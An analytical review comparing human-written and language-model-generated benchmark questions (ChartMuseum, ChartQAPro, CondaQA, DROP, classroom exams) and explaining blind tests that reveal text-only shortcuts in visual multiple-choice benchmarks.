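For *ChartMuseum*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 13 computer science researchers write questions about charts from 184 websites without help from language models. They worried that questions drafted by a model and then edited by people would be less realistic and less varied. They had also tried templates early in the project, but found the questions too similar and not good enough. Each question took about 20 minutes, including choosing the chart and reviewing the question, or roughly 400 hours in total.

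ChartMuseum has no model-written questions about the same charts, so it can't show whether the concern was justified. Tang and colleagues compared 50 of its questions with 50 from CharXiv, an earlier benchmark of charts from scientific papers. About half of each sample asked for an extreme, such as the highest or lowest value. The team judged that the reasoning required varied less across the CharXiv questions, but they didn't measure this.

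To check that people could answer the questions, three people answered each of 100 questions. The majority answer was correct 93% of the time, and individual accuracy ranged from 76% to 96%. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63.0% on the test set. Given the human accuracy, faulty questions are unlikely to have caused most of the model's errors.

ChartMuseum also depends much more on seeing the chart than ChartQA does. Tang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet copy out the text printed on each chart, then answer the questions from that text alone. It scored 74.1% on ChartQA this way, and 87.4% with the image. On ChartMuseum, it scored 15.2% without the image and 61.3% with it. This difference can't come only from who wrote the questions, since half of ChartQA is human-written. Many of ChartQA's charts have their values printed on them, and ChartMuseum's builders looked for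 questions that require visual reasoning.

GPT-5 later scored 62.9% on ChartMuseum, according to its leaderboard (ChartMuseum, 2025). *Chartography* reports that the best score without tools had reached 86% by July 2026. That is within the range of scores among the individual people who took the test.

### Where machine-made items are harder

Jiang and colleagues found that their machine-made items were harder than the human-made originals. They had a VLM turn charts from existing benchmarks into code, then used the code to draw ten new versions of each chart with different data. They kept the original question wherever it still made sense, and a program calculated the new answers.

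On ChartMuseum, GPT-5.4 scored 70.4% on the original charts and 71.8% when the charts were redrawn with the same data. With new data, its score fell to 55.4%. On ChartQA, new data made almost no difference. The model scored 92.7% on the original charts and 91.6% with new data.

Redrawn charts with the original data were no harder, so the redrawing itself can't explain the drop on ChartMuseum. Jiang and colleagues found that models failed most often when the new data called for a different line of visual reasoning. The models may also have seen some of the original charts in training. Who wrote the questions may have mattered too, because ChartMuseum's writers usually asked about a chart's main message. The answer may stand out in the original chart and be much harder to see once the numbers change.

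*ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) is a less direct example. It describes its 1,948 questions as human-written, but models helped to write many of them. Nine team members wrote the first questions, and GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude then generated more from these. People removed the generated questions that were too simple and revised the unclear ones. The paper doesn't give separate scores for human-written and model-drafted questions.

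Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.8% on ChartQAPro, far below its 90.5% on ChartQA and close to its 54.4% on ChartMuseum. Models have since improved much less on ChartQAPro, which models helped to write, than on ChartMuseum, which was written entirely by people. In July 2026, the best scores were 72% on ChartQAPro and 86% on ChartMuseum.

This doesn't mean that the models wrote better questions. ChartQAPro includes dashboards, conversations and questions with no answer, and people had filtered out the easy drafts. Some of its reference answers may also be wrong. When the team members checked one another's work, they initially agreed on only 66% of the answers, though they resolved the disagreements they found.

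### Questions drawn from students' analyses

*Chart Question Answering from Real-World Analytical Narratives* (Hutchinson, Jianu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method similar to that of ChartQA's augmented half, but with a newer language model and richer source material. The source material is 22 notebooks in which students analysed data, designed charts and explained what they found. A language model wrote multiple-choice questions from short passages of the explanations, without access to the charts.

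The model wrote 429 questions, and a visualisation expert kept 205 (48%). As with PolyChartQA, the discarded share isn't an error rate. Some of the discarded questions referred to charts the researchers couldn't recover, and others came from passages about topics such as the difficulty of collecting data.

GPT-4.1 answered 69.3% of the final questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among the five options. The same model scored 92.7% on Jiang and colleagues' sample of ChartQA, where it had to produce the answer itself. Questions written from text alone can therefore be harder than T5's.

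The source material probably accounts for much of the difference. More than a third of the questions involve several charts or several views of one chart, and the students were explaining their own analyses rather than summarising a single chart. Some of the difficulty comes from information missing from the images. In 33 questions, the correct option is "Cannot be determined from the visualization(s)", often because the original chart showed the needed value only when a reader moved the cursor over it. Hutchinson and colleagues didn't collect human-written questions about the same notebooks, so nobody knows whether the students would have asked harder ones.

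## Text benchmarks recreated by a language model, and exams taken by people

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of human-written and model-generated questions uses only text. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo recreate two reading-comprehension benchmarks, using the same kinds of passages and the same definition of a valid question as the original writers. All five models they tested scored higher on the generated questions, by an average of about 21 points on one benchmark and 7 on the other. Human test-takers found generated questions easier in some studies, about as hard in others, and harder in one small classroom experiment.

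### Negation, quantities and edited passages

Both benchmarks consist of questions about Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests reasoning about negation. According to one passage, for example, adult manatees lack incisors, canines and premolars, and the question is whether a skull with premolars could belong to an adult manatee. DROP tests reasoning about quantities. Its questions require operations such as subtracting, counting or sorting. One example is calculating how much more one Basquiat painting sold for in 2007 than another did in 2008.

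The benchmarks also contain edited versions of their items. For CondaQA, people edited each passage in three ways, rewording the negation, changing what it applies to, or removing it. For DROP, one kind of edit adds a step to the question, such as comparing a 2016 price with the 2007 and 2008 prices combined.

These edits let researchers measure consistency, the share of groups of related items in which a model gets every item right. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions, but his guitar and car survived. In the edited passage, only the car survived. The question for both passages is whether he could use his guitar after the fire, and the correct answer changes from yes to no. A model that answers yes both times has an accuracy of 50% on this pair but a consistency of zero.

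### Generating and filtering the questions

Gill and colleagues first gave GPT-4 Turbo the instructions that human crowdworkers had received. This worked badly, especially for CondaQA, where at most 4 of 16 questions in a trial sample were valid. They then wrote new prompts and had the model produce eight questions per passage. They filtered these with further calls to a language model and kept the first question that passed every filter.

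The CondaQA filters checked that a question was about an implication of the negation, didn't restate the negation, and had an acceptable type of answer. The DROP filters removed questions that were too simple, combined several questions in one, or required outside knowledge. The DROP prompt also described nine types of numerical reasoning. A similar addition to the CondaQA prompt reduced validity from 81% to 38% in the trial samples, so the researchers left it out.

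One of the researchers then judged more than 100 questions for each benchmark and found 72.8% valid for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP. The share of valid edits ranged from 65% (adding a step to a DROP question) to 98% (removing a negation). GPT-4 Turbo had probably not just repeated questions from its training data, because in samples of 50, none of the CondaQA questions and nine of the DROP questions paraphrased a human-written question about the same passage.

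### Which questions researchers preferred

In a separate study, 16 researchers and doctoral students in natural language processing compared generated questions and edits with human-written ones. They imagined they were building the benchmark, and chose whichever item better met its specification.

The participants slightly preferred the generated questions. The published percentages correspond to 11 wins for generated CondaQA questions, 10 for human-written ones, and 10 ties. For DROP, the generated questions won 8 times, lost 6 times, and tied 18 times. The participants also rated slightly more of the generated questions as valid (65% against 58% for CondaQA, and 81% against 78% for DROP). Results for the edits varied; for example, participants preferred GPT-4 Turbo's rewordings of negations but preferred the additions that people made to DROP questions.

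The preference looks stronger in the pairs where both the participant and one of the researchers considered the generated question valid. In those pairs, generated questions won 8 to 3 on CondaQA and 7 to 1 on DROP. But this selection removes poor generated questions without removing poor human-written ones, so it favours the model.

Experts can also approve questions whose weaknesses appear only when people take the test. In *Looks good on paper*, 109 university lecturers assembled mock exams from a mix of human-written and model-generated questions, and 45% of the questions they chose were model-generated. When 336 first-year students answered questions of both kinds, the model-generated ones performed worse overall on psychometric measures, which are statistics calculated from test-takers' answers.

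### Scores on the original and recreated benchmarks

Before testing any models, Gill and colleagues had 59 people answer the valid generated questions. Three people answered each question, and it stayed in the set only if at least two agreed on the answer.

PolyChartQA usually kept a question only if GPT-4.1 had answered it correctly. In this study, a question that GPT-4 Turbo couldn't answer could stay in the benchmark as long as people agreed on the answer, so filtering out questions the model got wrong can't explain the higher scores.

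Each cell in the table gives the percentage score on human-written items, then on generated items. DROP's F1 score measures how many words a response shares with the reference answer, and numerical answers must match exactly. Consistency on CondaQA covers the original passage and all three edits.

| Answerer | CondaQA accuracy | CondaQA consistency | DROP F1 | DROP consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
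| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 / 79.7 | 39.5 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 81.8 | 28.0 / 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 / 84.1 | 37.2 / 47.7 | 61.7 / 84.8 | 34.0 / 60.0 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 / 83.1 | 41.9 / 52.3 | 74.3 / 90.9 | 60.0 / 76.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 / 81.4 | 51.2 / 36.4 | 50.5 / 74.6 | 28.0 / 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 / 76.3 | 39.5 / 38.6 | 57.9 / 75.8 | 22.0 / 44.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's gain on its own DROP questions was similar to the other models' gains. On CondaQA, the order of the models changed.

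The CondaQA results are imprecise because the generated set has only 59 questions. The margin of error on a difference between two independent samples of that size is about 15 points, which is more than any model gained in the main test. The gains also depend on how the models received the questions. In the main test, a model answered questions about a passage and its edited versions in a single chat. When Gill and colleagues used a separate chat for each version, the average gain in accuracy rose from 7 to 9 points, but the change varied widely between models. Qwen's gain rose from 5.6 to 17 points, while Llama went from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 1.7.

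The clearest exception to the general pattern was Llama's consistency on CondaQA, which was almost 15 points lower on the generated items. This difference nearly disappeared with separate chats (27.9% on human-written items and 27.3% on generated ones). Llama seems to have benefited from seeing related passages together, and much more so on the human-written items.

### An unusually hard sample of DROP

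The DROP gains are larger, but the sample of human-written questions may exaggerate them. It contains only questions to which people later added a step, and models scored much lower on these than on DROP questions in general. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on this sample, 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original test set, and 84.8 on the generated questions. On the larger set of original DROP questions that people had edited, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 70.9. Compared with these larger sets, the gains on generated questions are 1.7 points for GPT-4o, 6.6 for o3-mini and 3.7 for Llama.

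These smaller figures may not be the right ones. The generated questions and the small human-written sample come from the same group of passages, while the larger sets include others. The small sample gives the fairer comparison if those passages are unusually hard, but it overstates the gap if people tended to add steps to questions that were already hard. Gill and colleagues considered whether the sample was hard because many of its answers are numbers, but rejected this explanation because the generated set has an even larger share of numerical answers. DROP has up to 70 human-written questions per passage, so testing the models on all of those about the same passages would help show which comparison is fairer.

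The two sets also went through different filters. DROP's original writers had to come up with questions that BiDAF, an older reading-comprehension model, couldn't answer, while GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement. Only the generated questions went through the agreement check, which may have removed some that were difficult rather than ambiguous. Both differences would make the human-written set harder than the generated one.

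### Why the generated questions may be easier

Gill and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo followed the guidelines closely and produced simple items, while people interpreted the guidelines more loosely and added "extra flair". That would explain why researchers approved of the generated items and why models scored higher on them. The generated items may also follow regular patterns that models can exploit, or be less creative than the human-written ones.

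Gill and colleagues didn't measure creativity or look for exploitable patterns. The only aspect of simplicity they tested was the length of CondaQA questions, which averaged 27 words when written by people and 18 when generated. But length can't be a general explanation, because GPT-4.1's questions in PolyChartQA were slightly longer than the student's and still easier.

Two questions about the same American football game show how a generated question can meet the guidelines without requiring much reasoning. A person asked, "How many more yards was the last touchdown than the first?" To answer, a model has to find both touchdowns and subtract one distance from the other. GPT-4 Turbo asked how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored, which a model can answer without counting because the passage describes his final touchdown as his second of the game. The pattern was reversed for another game, where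 a person asked only for the length of the longest field goal and GPT-4 Turbo asked for the difference between two field goals.

The prompts may also have made the questions easier. Gill and colleagues broke the writing task into small steps and checked each one, which raised validity but may have made the questions more predictable. They mentioned this possibility but didn't test it.

### Exams with model-written questions

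Witsken, Crk and Gultepe (2025), in *LLMs in the Classroom*, found that students in a university course on operating systems did worse on generated questions than on their instructor's, which suggests that generated questions are not simpler in general. ChatGPT-4o wrote alternatives to 24 of the instructor's 32 multiple-choice questions, and each student received one version of each question at random. Students averaged 74% on the ChatGPT questions and 83% on the instructor's.

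The instructor had checked that each alternative was clear, had one correct answer and required similar effort. Most of ChatGPT's drafts failed this check, and each time the researchers ran the same prompt again in a new chat. Obvious errors in the questions are therefore unlikely to explain the lower scores. Witsken and colleagues suggest that the students may have been used to the instructor's way of asking questions.

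The study has usable data from only 23 students, and the two averages don't seem to cover the same questions. There are 459 responses to the instructor's questions and 255 to ChatGPT's. Random assignment of 24 pairs would produce about 276 responses to each set, so the instructor's total almost certainly includes the eight questions without an alternative, which would add about 184. If students averaged 95% on those eight, their average on the instructor's other questions would be about 75%, and the 9-point gap would almost disappear. If the eight were harder than the rest, the true gap would be larger.

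Other studies found generated questions easier. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, 24 interns and residents answered 78% of AI-generated questions correctly and 69% of human-written ones. Test-takers in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* also did significantly better on the AI-generated questions. In both studies, the two kinds of question separated stronger from weaker test-takers about equally well.

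The largest of these studies found the biggest difference, but it wasn't a randomised comparison. Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, gave about 1,200 students in 71 college classes questions that o3-mini had written for their courses. Another 478 students in 20 statistics classes received questions from a practice exam for Advanced Placement Statistics, a standardised American course. Students answered about 60% of the generated questions correctly, compared with 39% of the exam questions. The generated questions were still much easier after the researchers used a common pre-test to adjust for differences in ability, even though each class received only the ten that o3-mini had rated hardest. But most of the generated exams covered subjects other than statistics, so the difference may not be due only to who wrote the questions.

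The best-controlled study, *Psychometric Performance and Student Perceptions of AI- versus Human-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, randomly assigned 258 medical students to one of two 112-question mock exams. ChatGPT wrote one exam, which Gemini checked, and senior medical students wrote the other. Scores were slightly higher on the human-written exam, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

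Two smaller comparisons had similar results. In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items*, the average score was 67% on 24 generated questions and 65% on human-written questions about the same topics. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) found that generated and human-written reading questions were similarly difficult for Portuguese schoolchildren.

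*The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) pools three earlier medical studies that used ChatGPT 3.5. The model's questions were 5.9 points easier on average than human-written ones, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 points harder to 20.2 points easier, so the pooled result doesn't establish which kind is easier.

An average can also hide the fact that some questions are too easy and others too hard. IEA (2025) compared generated questions with those from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. The generated multiple-choice mathematics questions were often too easy, and the generated science questions that required written answers were often too hard.

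### Chart questions for people

Almost all of this evidence comes from text. The main exception is VILA, a system for generating chart-reading questions, which Cui, Ge and colleagues present in *Promises and Pitfalls*. They had GPT-4 write code that created a dataset and drew a chart from it. GPT-4 then received the data and the code, but not the image, wrote a multiple-choice question and checked its own work. The researchers rated all 1,404 questions using rules based on the judgements of 11 visualisation experts, and kept 1,103.

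They used this collection to build a test with the same combinations of chart type and task as VLAT, an existing human-written test of chart reading. 87 people took both tests, about half starting with each. They averaged 77% on the generated test and 76% on the human-written one, and people who did well on one usually did well on the other (the correlation between scores was 0.70).

Matching the tasks probably helped make the tests equally difficult, because differences in the mix of questions explained part of the gap in PolyChartQA.

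Some of the rejected questions were too hard for people, because GPT-4 could calculate answers from the data that nobody could read from the chart. For example, it generated a question about which state on a map had the highest innovation score, although several states shared the darkest colour. Others required averages of stacked bar segments that are very difficult to compare by eye.

### Why people and models find different questions hard

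People can find a question easy even when models often get it wrong. On the original CondaQA, people were consistent on 81.6% of the complete groups, while o3-mini was consistent on 45.9%. Other questions are harder for people than for models, since a model may have memorised a fact that most students have never learned.

In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) compared how often language models and people answered Japanese quiz questions correctly. The models had more trouble than people with questions whose answers were numerical or had no Wikipedia entry. A generator that avoids such questions would help models more than people.

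The wording of a question may also affect people and models differently. In the operating systems course, ChatGPT's questions were worded more like the textbook than the instructor's were. That wording might be unfamiliar to students who had learned mainly from lectures, but easier for a model trained on similar textbooks. This is a guess, because Witsken and colleagues didn't give the questions to any models.

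A model's difficulty labels for the questions it generates are a poor guide to what students find hard. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), a model's labels for 378 questions mainly reflected text length and the type of thinking the model had assigned to each question. When students answered generated questions during lectures, they made no errors on about 70% of them. *From Model to Classroom* found that models' difficulty estimates agreed more closely with experts' opinions than with students'.

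### Which findings apply to images

The distinction between validity and difficulty applies to images. The student who checked GPT-4.1's questions for PolyChartQA approved every question that was kept, but most models still scored higher on them than on the human-written ones. Expert approval of a visual benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is for VLMs.

The size of the gap on DROP is a poor guide to how large it would be with images. The gap may depend on an unusual sample, and it doesn't reflect errors in perception, one of the main difficulties of visual tasks. GPT-4 Turbo received every word of its source passage, whereas a VLM can misread a chart or overlook a small object. Such errors could limit which questions the VLM writes, and text experiments can't measure that effect.

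The exam results are even less informative about VLMs, because they concern human test-takers and mostly text. Isley and colleagues excluded exam questions with figures or tables. VILA does involve images, and it suggests that generated questions can be as difficult for people as human-written ones when the tasks match and experts remove bad items. Cui and colleagues didn't test any VLMs on the two tests. Doing so would show whether questions equally hard for people are also equally hard for models, although VLMs may have seen the older, human-written test in training.

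## Tests with the image removed

If a model can answer a visual question without the image, the question isn't testing vision. A set of questions may be easy because its images are easy to read or because its text gives the answers away. The score gaps described so far don't separate these causes, but blind tests, which withhold the image or video, can. These tests show that the text of multiple-choice questions with model-written distractors can give away almost every answer. Many human-written questions also give away their answers, so model authorship is only one source of the problem.

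### Two kinds of blind test

The simpler test gives an existing model the question and its options without the image. The stricter test first trains a model on other questions from the same benchmark and their correct answers, then withholds the image. Both tests report the model's accuracy without the image minus chance accuracy.

This measure isn't the share of questions that text alone can answer. Suppose a model knows a share *s* of the answers from the text and guesses at random on the rest. With *K* options, its blind accuracy *b* is:

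b = s + (1 − s) / K, so s = (b − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, report that models can answer 40–60% of the questions in three video benchmarks from text alone, including lucky guesses. On VideoMME, where each question has four options, GPT-5 scored 48.2% without the video. After correction for random guessing, that score falls to about 31%. The correction is rough, because a model can often rule out one or two options without being able to identify the answer.

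A model that hasn't been trained on a benchmark's questions can still answer some of them using common sense and knowledge of the world. One question in a video training set asks in which direction a person is pouring cooking oil, and the options are into the sink, onto the floor, onto the counter and into the wok. Common sense is enough to choose the wok without seeing the video. But such a model hasn't learned patterns specific to the benchmark, such as a common answer to counting questions or a typical phrasing of the correct option. A model trained on the questions can learn these patterns, so the stricter test, which uses a trained model, can find shortcuts that the simpler one misses.

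The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without their images. They compared a prompt that didn't mention the missing image with one that did and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks. Many benchmark builders use the second kind of prompt to screen their questions, so they probably underestimate how well models can answer from the text alone.

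### Driving questions with distractors by Gemini 2.5

The clearest case of leakage from model-written options is in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, by Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) at Zoox, a self-driving car company. They began with about 60,000 ten-second clips of traffic seen from above. Each clip had a rule-based label for what one road user was doing, such as reversing, making a U-turn or changing lanes, or "agent not visible" if that road user wasn't in view.

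Gemini 2.5 first turned each label into a question and a correct answer, with instructions to add nothing beyond the label. It then used the question, the clip and the correct answer to write three plausible but wrong options. The researchers checked that the correct answer was equally likely to appear in each position, and read a random sample to look for obvious giveaways, such as differences in length or jargon. Expert labellers averaged 88.7% accuracy on 360 of the questions.

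Without the video, three untrained models scored 5 to 13 points above the 25% expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the distractors, scored highest. A builder who ran only this test might have concluded the leak was modest.

Kulgod and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, a small VLM, by training it further on the training questions with their videos. It then scored 93.8% on held-out questions, more than the human experts did. When the researchers blanked the video, it still scored 91.9% on the questions that didn't offer "agent not visible" as an option. Before fine-tuning, it had scored 23.4% on these questions, slightly below chance.

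The researchers separately reported results for questions with the option "agent not visible" because a blank video looks like a clip in which the road user isn't visible. When that option was correct, the model chose it almost every time, which doesn't show whether it used shortcuts. When the option was wrong, a model that relied on the video should still have chosen it. The fine-tuned model instead answered 64.7% of these questions correctly, so the wording of the options often influenced its choice more than the blank video did.

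To repair the benchmark, the researchers kept every question and correct answer but replaced the distractors. For each question, they drew three other labels. For each label, they took the correct answer from another clip and changed only the name of the road user. The table shows accuracy without video on both versions. The two Qwen2-VL-2B rows cover only questions without the "agent not visible" option.

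| Answerer | Distractors by Gemini 2.5 | Answers from other clips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 38.1% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 32.7% | 19.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained | 29.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, untrained | 23.4% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, fine-tuned | 91.9% | 27.9% |

Models could still answer the repaired questions with the video. Qwen2-VL-2B, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 75.7% on them. It reached 92.1% when the researchers also trained the part of the model that processes images and left the answer options out of some early training questions.

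The study covers one task and one fine-tuned model. Kulgod and colleagues note that Gemini may have seen little video of this kind, which could have made its distractors more formulaic than usual. They also had no human-written distractors to compare, so the result shows how badly model-written options can give away the answer, but not whether human-written options would have done so less.

### How a known answer leaves a trace

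The researchers didn't identify the cues that Qwen2-VL-2B learned, but the cues may come from how Gemini wrote the options. Gemini wrote the correct answer by restating a label, and the distractors by inventing alternatives to a sentence it already had. These two tasks tend to produce different text.

Consider an invented example. The correct answer is "The car changes lanes to the left." A writer who needs wrong but plausible alternatives will probably alter one part at a time:

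- "The car changes lanes to the right."
- "The car turns left at the junction."
- "The car slows down and stays in its lane."

Two of the four options mention changing lanes and two mention the left, but only the correct answer mentions both. The other options are derived from it, so a reader who has never seen the clip can find it by choosing the option that has most in common with the rest. Over thousands of questions, distractors may also differ from correct answers in subtler ways, such as using certain verbs more often, adding an extra detail, or describing manoeuvres that the labels don't include.

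A text-only model can exploit any such difference. For an option with wording *x*, it can learn the ratio:

r(x) = P(x | correct answer) / P(x | distractor)

It then picks the option with the highest ratio. Training on tens of thousands of questions can reveal a difference too small for a person to notice in a sample, which is probably why the manual check found nothing.

Taking distractors from other clips removes the difference at its source. Every option is now a sentence that Gemini wrote as a correct answer, so its style no longer separates right from wrong. The only thing left to learn is how common each manoeuvre is. If the distractor labels are drawn with equal probability, the chance that option *a* is correct, given the options *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, is:

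p(a) / [p(a) + p(b) + p(c) + p(d)]

where *p* is the frequency of each label in the dataset. With equal frequencies, this is exactly 25%. The actual frequencies of the visible manoeuvres ranged from 6.0% to 7.9%, and always choosing the most common of the four would yield about 27%. The fine-tuned model's 27.9% is close to that, so almost nothing else seems to have leaked.

Builders can't always use the correct answers to other questions as distractors. The answers in the driving study describe a dozen manoeuvres and fit almost any clip, but the correct answer to a question about one operation may make no sense for another. SUREON, the surgical benchmark, therefore kept model-written distractors but revised them to resemble correct answers. Its blind filter used both models trained on the dataset and models that weren't.

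Perez and colleagues tested how these steps affected training. A VLM trained on 176,600 questions with the original distractors scored 22.4% on the finished benchmark, only 8.7 points more than without the video. With the revised distractors and the same number of questions, it scored 39.5%, and the video added 16.8 points. Removing the questions that blind models could solve left 76,000, and training on those raised the score to 48.2%, with the video adding 29.1 points. The model had learned to look for cues in the text from the leaky options, and it learned more about surgery from the much smaller set of cleaner questions.

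### Regular answers in template-built benchmarks

Besides distractors, patterns in a benchmark's questions and answers can also create shortcuts. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in several benchmarks, including VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and distances in videos of indoor scenes, and CV-Bench, which asks about counts, positions and depth in images. Both build their questions from templates.

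The patterns are easy to describe once found. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". Some CV-Bench questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are closer in 60 of the 64 such questions that mention them, and bookcases are closer in none of the 42 that mention them. Dishwashers vary little in size between scenes, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size without the image.

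To measure how much of a benchmark a model can answer from such patterns, the researchers split its questions into five parts. They trained Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, on four parts and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each part had served as the test. They compared the result with the same model's score before this training. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gives to the correct option, and for numerical questions it depends on how close the model's answer is to the correct one.

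| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The simpler test, which uses an untrained model, can miss differences in how well benchmarks can be answered without the image. The untrained model scored 24.2 on MMStar, whose questions were selected to require the image, and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. After training, its score rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and by 13.6 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions.

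A model can benefit from these patterns without training on the test set, because training questions made with the same templates contain them too. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 such questions about other scenes, its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it. The model could therefore achieve almost all of what looked like an improvement in spatial understanding without seeing the video.

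They then used hand-written rules to remove the 54% of VSI-Bench questions with the most predictable answers. The fine-tuned model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference between the two scores unchanged on average, so the choice of questions mattered. Some predictable questions remain, and the smaller set has a different mix of question types.

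Discarding the questions that an untrained model can solve isn't enough. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, made multiple-choice questions from Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people performing simple actions with objects. Each clip has a template such as "moving X left", and the distractors were other templates with the same objects filled in. The researchers removed every question that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly without the video in all three attempts.

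Without the video, the model answered 19.3% of the remaining test questions correctly, which was below chance because the filter had removed the questions it got right. After fine-tuning on the filtered training questions with their videos, it answered 49.8% correctly without the video. All seven models in the study gained at least 20 points from this fine-tuning, and the gain was large even with only 1,000 training questions.

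These distractors, like the repaired ones in the driving study, were correct answers for other clips, so borrowing answers doesn't guarantee a benchmark free of cues that models can exploit. Shin and colleagues don't say which cue the models learned. It may be that some actions are more common with certain objects. The filter could also have introduced a pattern, because it kept questions whose correct answers the original model assigned a low probability, and a model can learn to avoid the answer it would otherwise choose.

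The fine-tuned model's greater reliance on text carried over to Perception Test, a benchmark with freely written options. Fine-tuning raised accuracy without the video from 21.3% to 38.3%, while accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1%.

Sometimes a single word in the question gives away the answer. For example, the name of an instrument that surgeons use mainly for cutting suggests that the action is cutting. *SurgCheck* (2026) tested a fine-tuned VLM on questions about surgical images. On questions about the action being performed, the model scored 79.4 with the image and 72.6 without it. Small wording changes, such as replacing the instrument's name with "tool", caused large drops in score even though the image and the correct answer stayed the same.

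### Options that match the image

A blind test withholds the image, but a benchmark item can also fail because a model can answer it from the image and options without reading the question. In *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025) gave five small VLMs the image or video and the options from six benchmarks, but not the question. Average accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 61.1% with the question included.

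The explanation is that the correct option often describes something in the picture and the distractors don't. The researchers confirmed this with CLIP, a model that measures how well text fits an image. Choosing the option that best fit the image, without using the question, gave the right answer 42.1% of the time.

In NExT-QA, a benchmark of everyday videos, the distractors are answers to similar questions about other videos, and annotators checked them by hand. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.3% without the question, compared with 20% for guessing. Using real answers as distractors makes it harder to pick out the correct option by its style, but they may mention a dog or a swimming pool that isn't in the video. The driving study avoided this problem because all four options described the same road user and differed only in the manoeuvre.

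Zhang, Li and Fernando tried to fix the bias with model-written distractors. A VLM described the video, and a language model used the description, the question and the correct answer to write 128 wrong options. The researchers grouped these by meaning and kept the option from each group that best fitted the video. With the new options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on NExT-QA fell to 25.6%, close to chance, when the model wasn't given the question, and from 79.6% to 50.4% when it was.

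Part of that second drop could come from new distractors that are also acceptable answers, since options chosen to fit the video are more likely to be true of it. The language model also saw the correct answer while writing the distractors, as Gemini did in the driving study. Other tools for writing hard distractors, such as AutoConverter, see it too. Options made this way need the stricter text-only test before anyone can call them free of shortcuts.

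### Shortcuts in human-written questions

Researchers knew about text shortcuts long before language models wrote benchmarks. COCO-VQA, one of the first large visual question-answering datasets, contains about 614,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about photographs. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, report that relatively simple models scored 49.6% on it using the question alone. The models had been trained on the dataset, so the figure corresponds to the stricter test.

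The crowdworkers were told to stump a smart robot, but they asked about ordinary scenes, which are predictable. The question "What color are the trees?" occurs 73 times, and the most common answer is "green" for 70 of them. About 38% of all the questions have a yes-or-no answer, and the answer to almost 59% of those is "yes".

Such patterns can make a model look far more capable than it is. The system that won a 2016 competition on the dataset answered 83% of its yes-or-no questions correctly. Kafle and Kanan then asked it whether there was a person in the photo, using equal numbers of photos with and without people. It was right 47% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

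MMMU, a benchmark of questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, leaks in a different way. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, although training on the benchmark's text hardly helped Qwen2-7B. GPT-4o's high score therefore probably comes from knowledge it already had. For example, a model that has learned biology may be able to answer a question about a diagram of a cell from the text alone.

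A later version, MMMU-Pro, removed questions that text-only models could answer, but newer models could soon answer many of the remaining ones without images. Asadi and colleagues tested three such models on its 1,730 four-option questions. The models answered between 44.6% and 49.6% correctly without images, and between 68% and 81% with them. Some of the correct answers given without images may have been remembered rather than deduced, since the questions are on the web and could be in the training data, and removing the images doesn't distinguish between the two.

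On the video benchmarks, too, newer models mostly score higher without the video. GPT-4o scored 47.0% on VideoMME without the video and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2%, although the builders had screened out questions that a leading model could answer from text. Blind scores depend on the model as well as the benchmark, so a question that passed this kind of screening in 2024 may fail it with a model from 2026.

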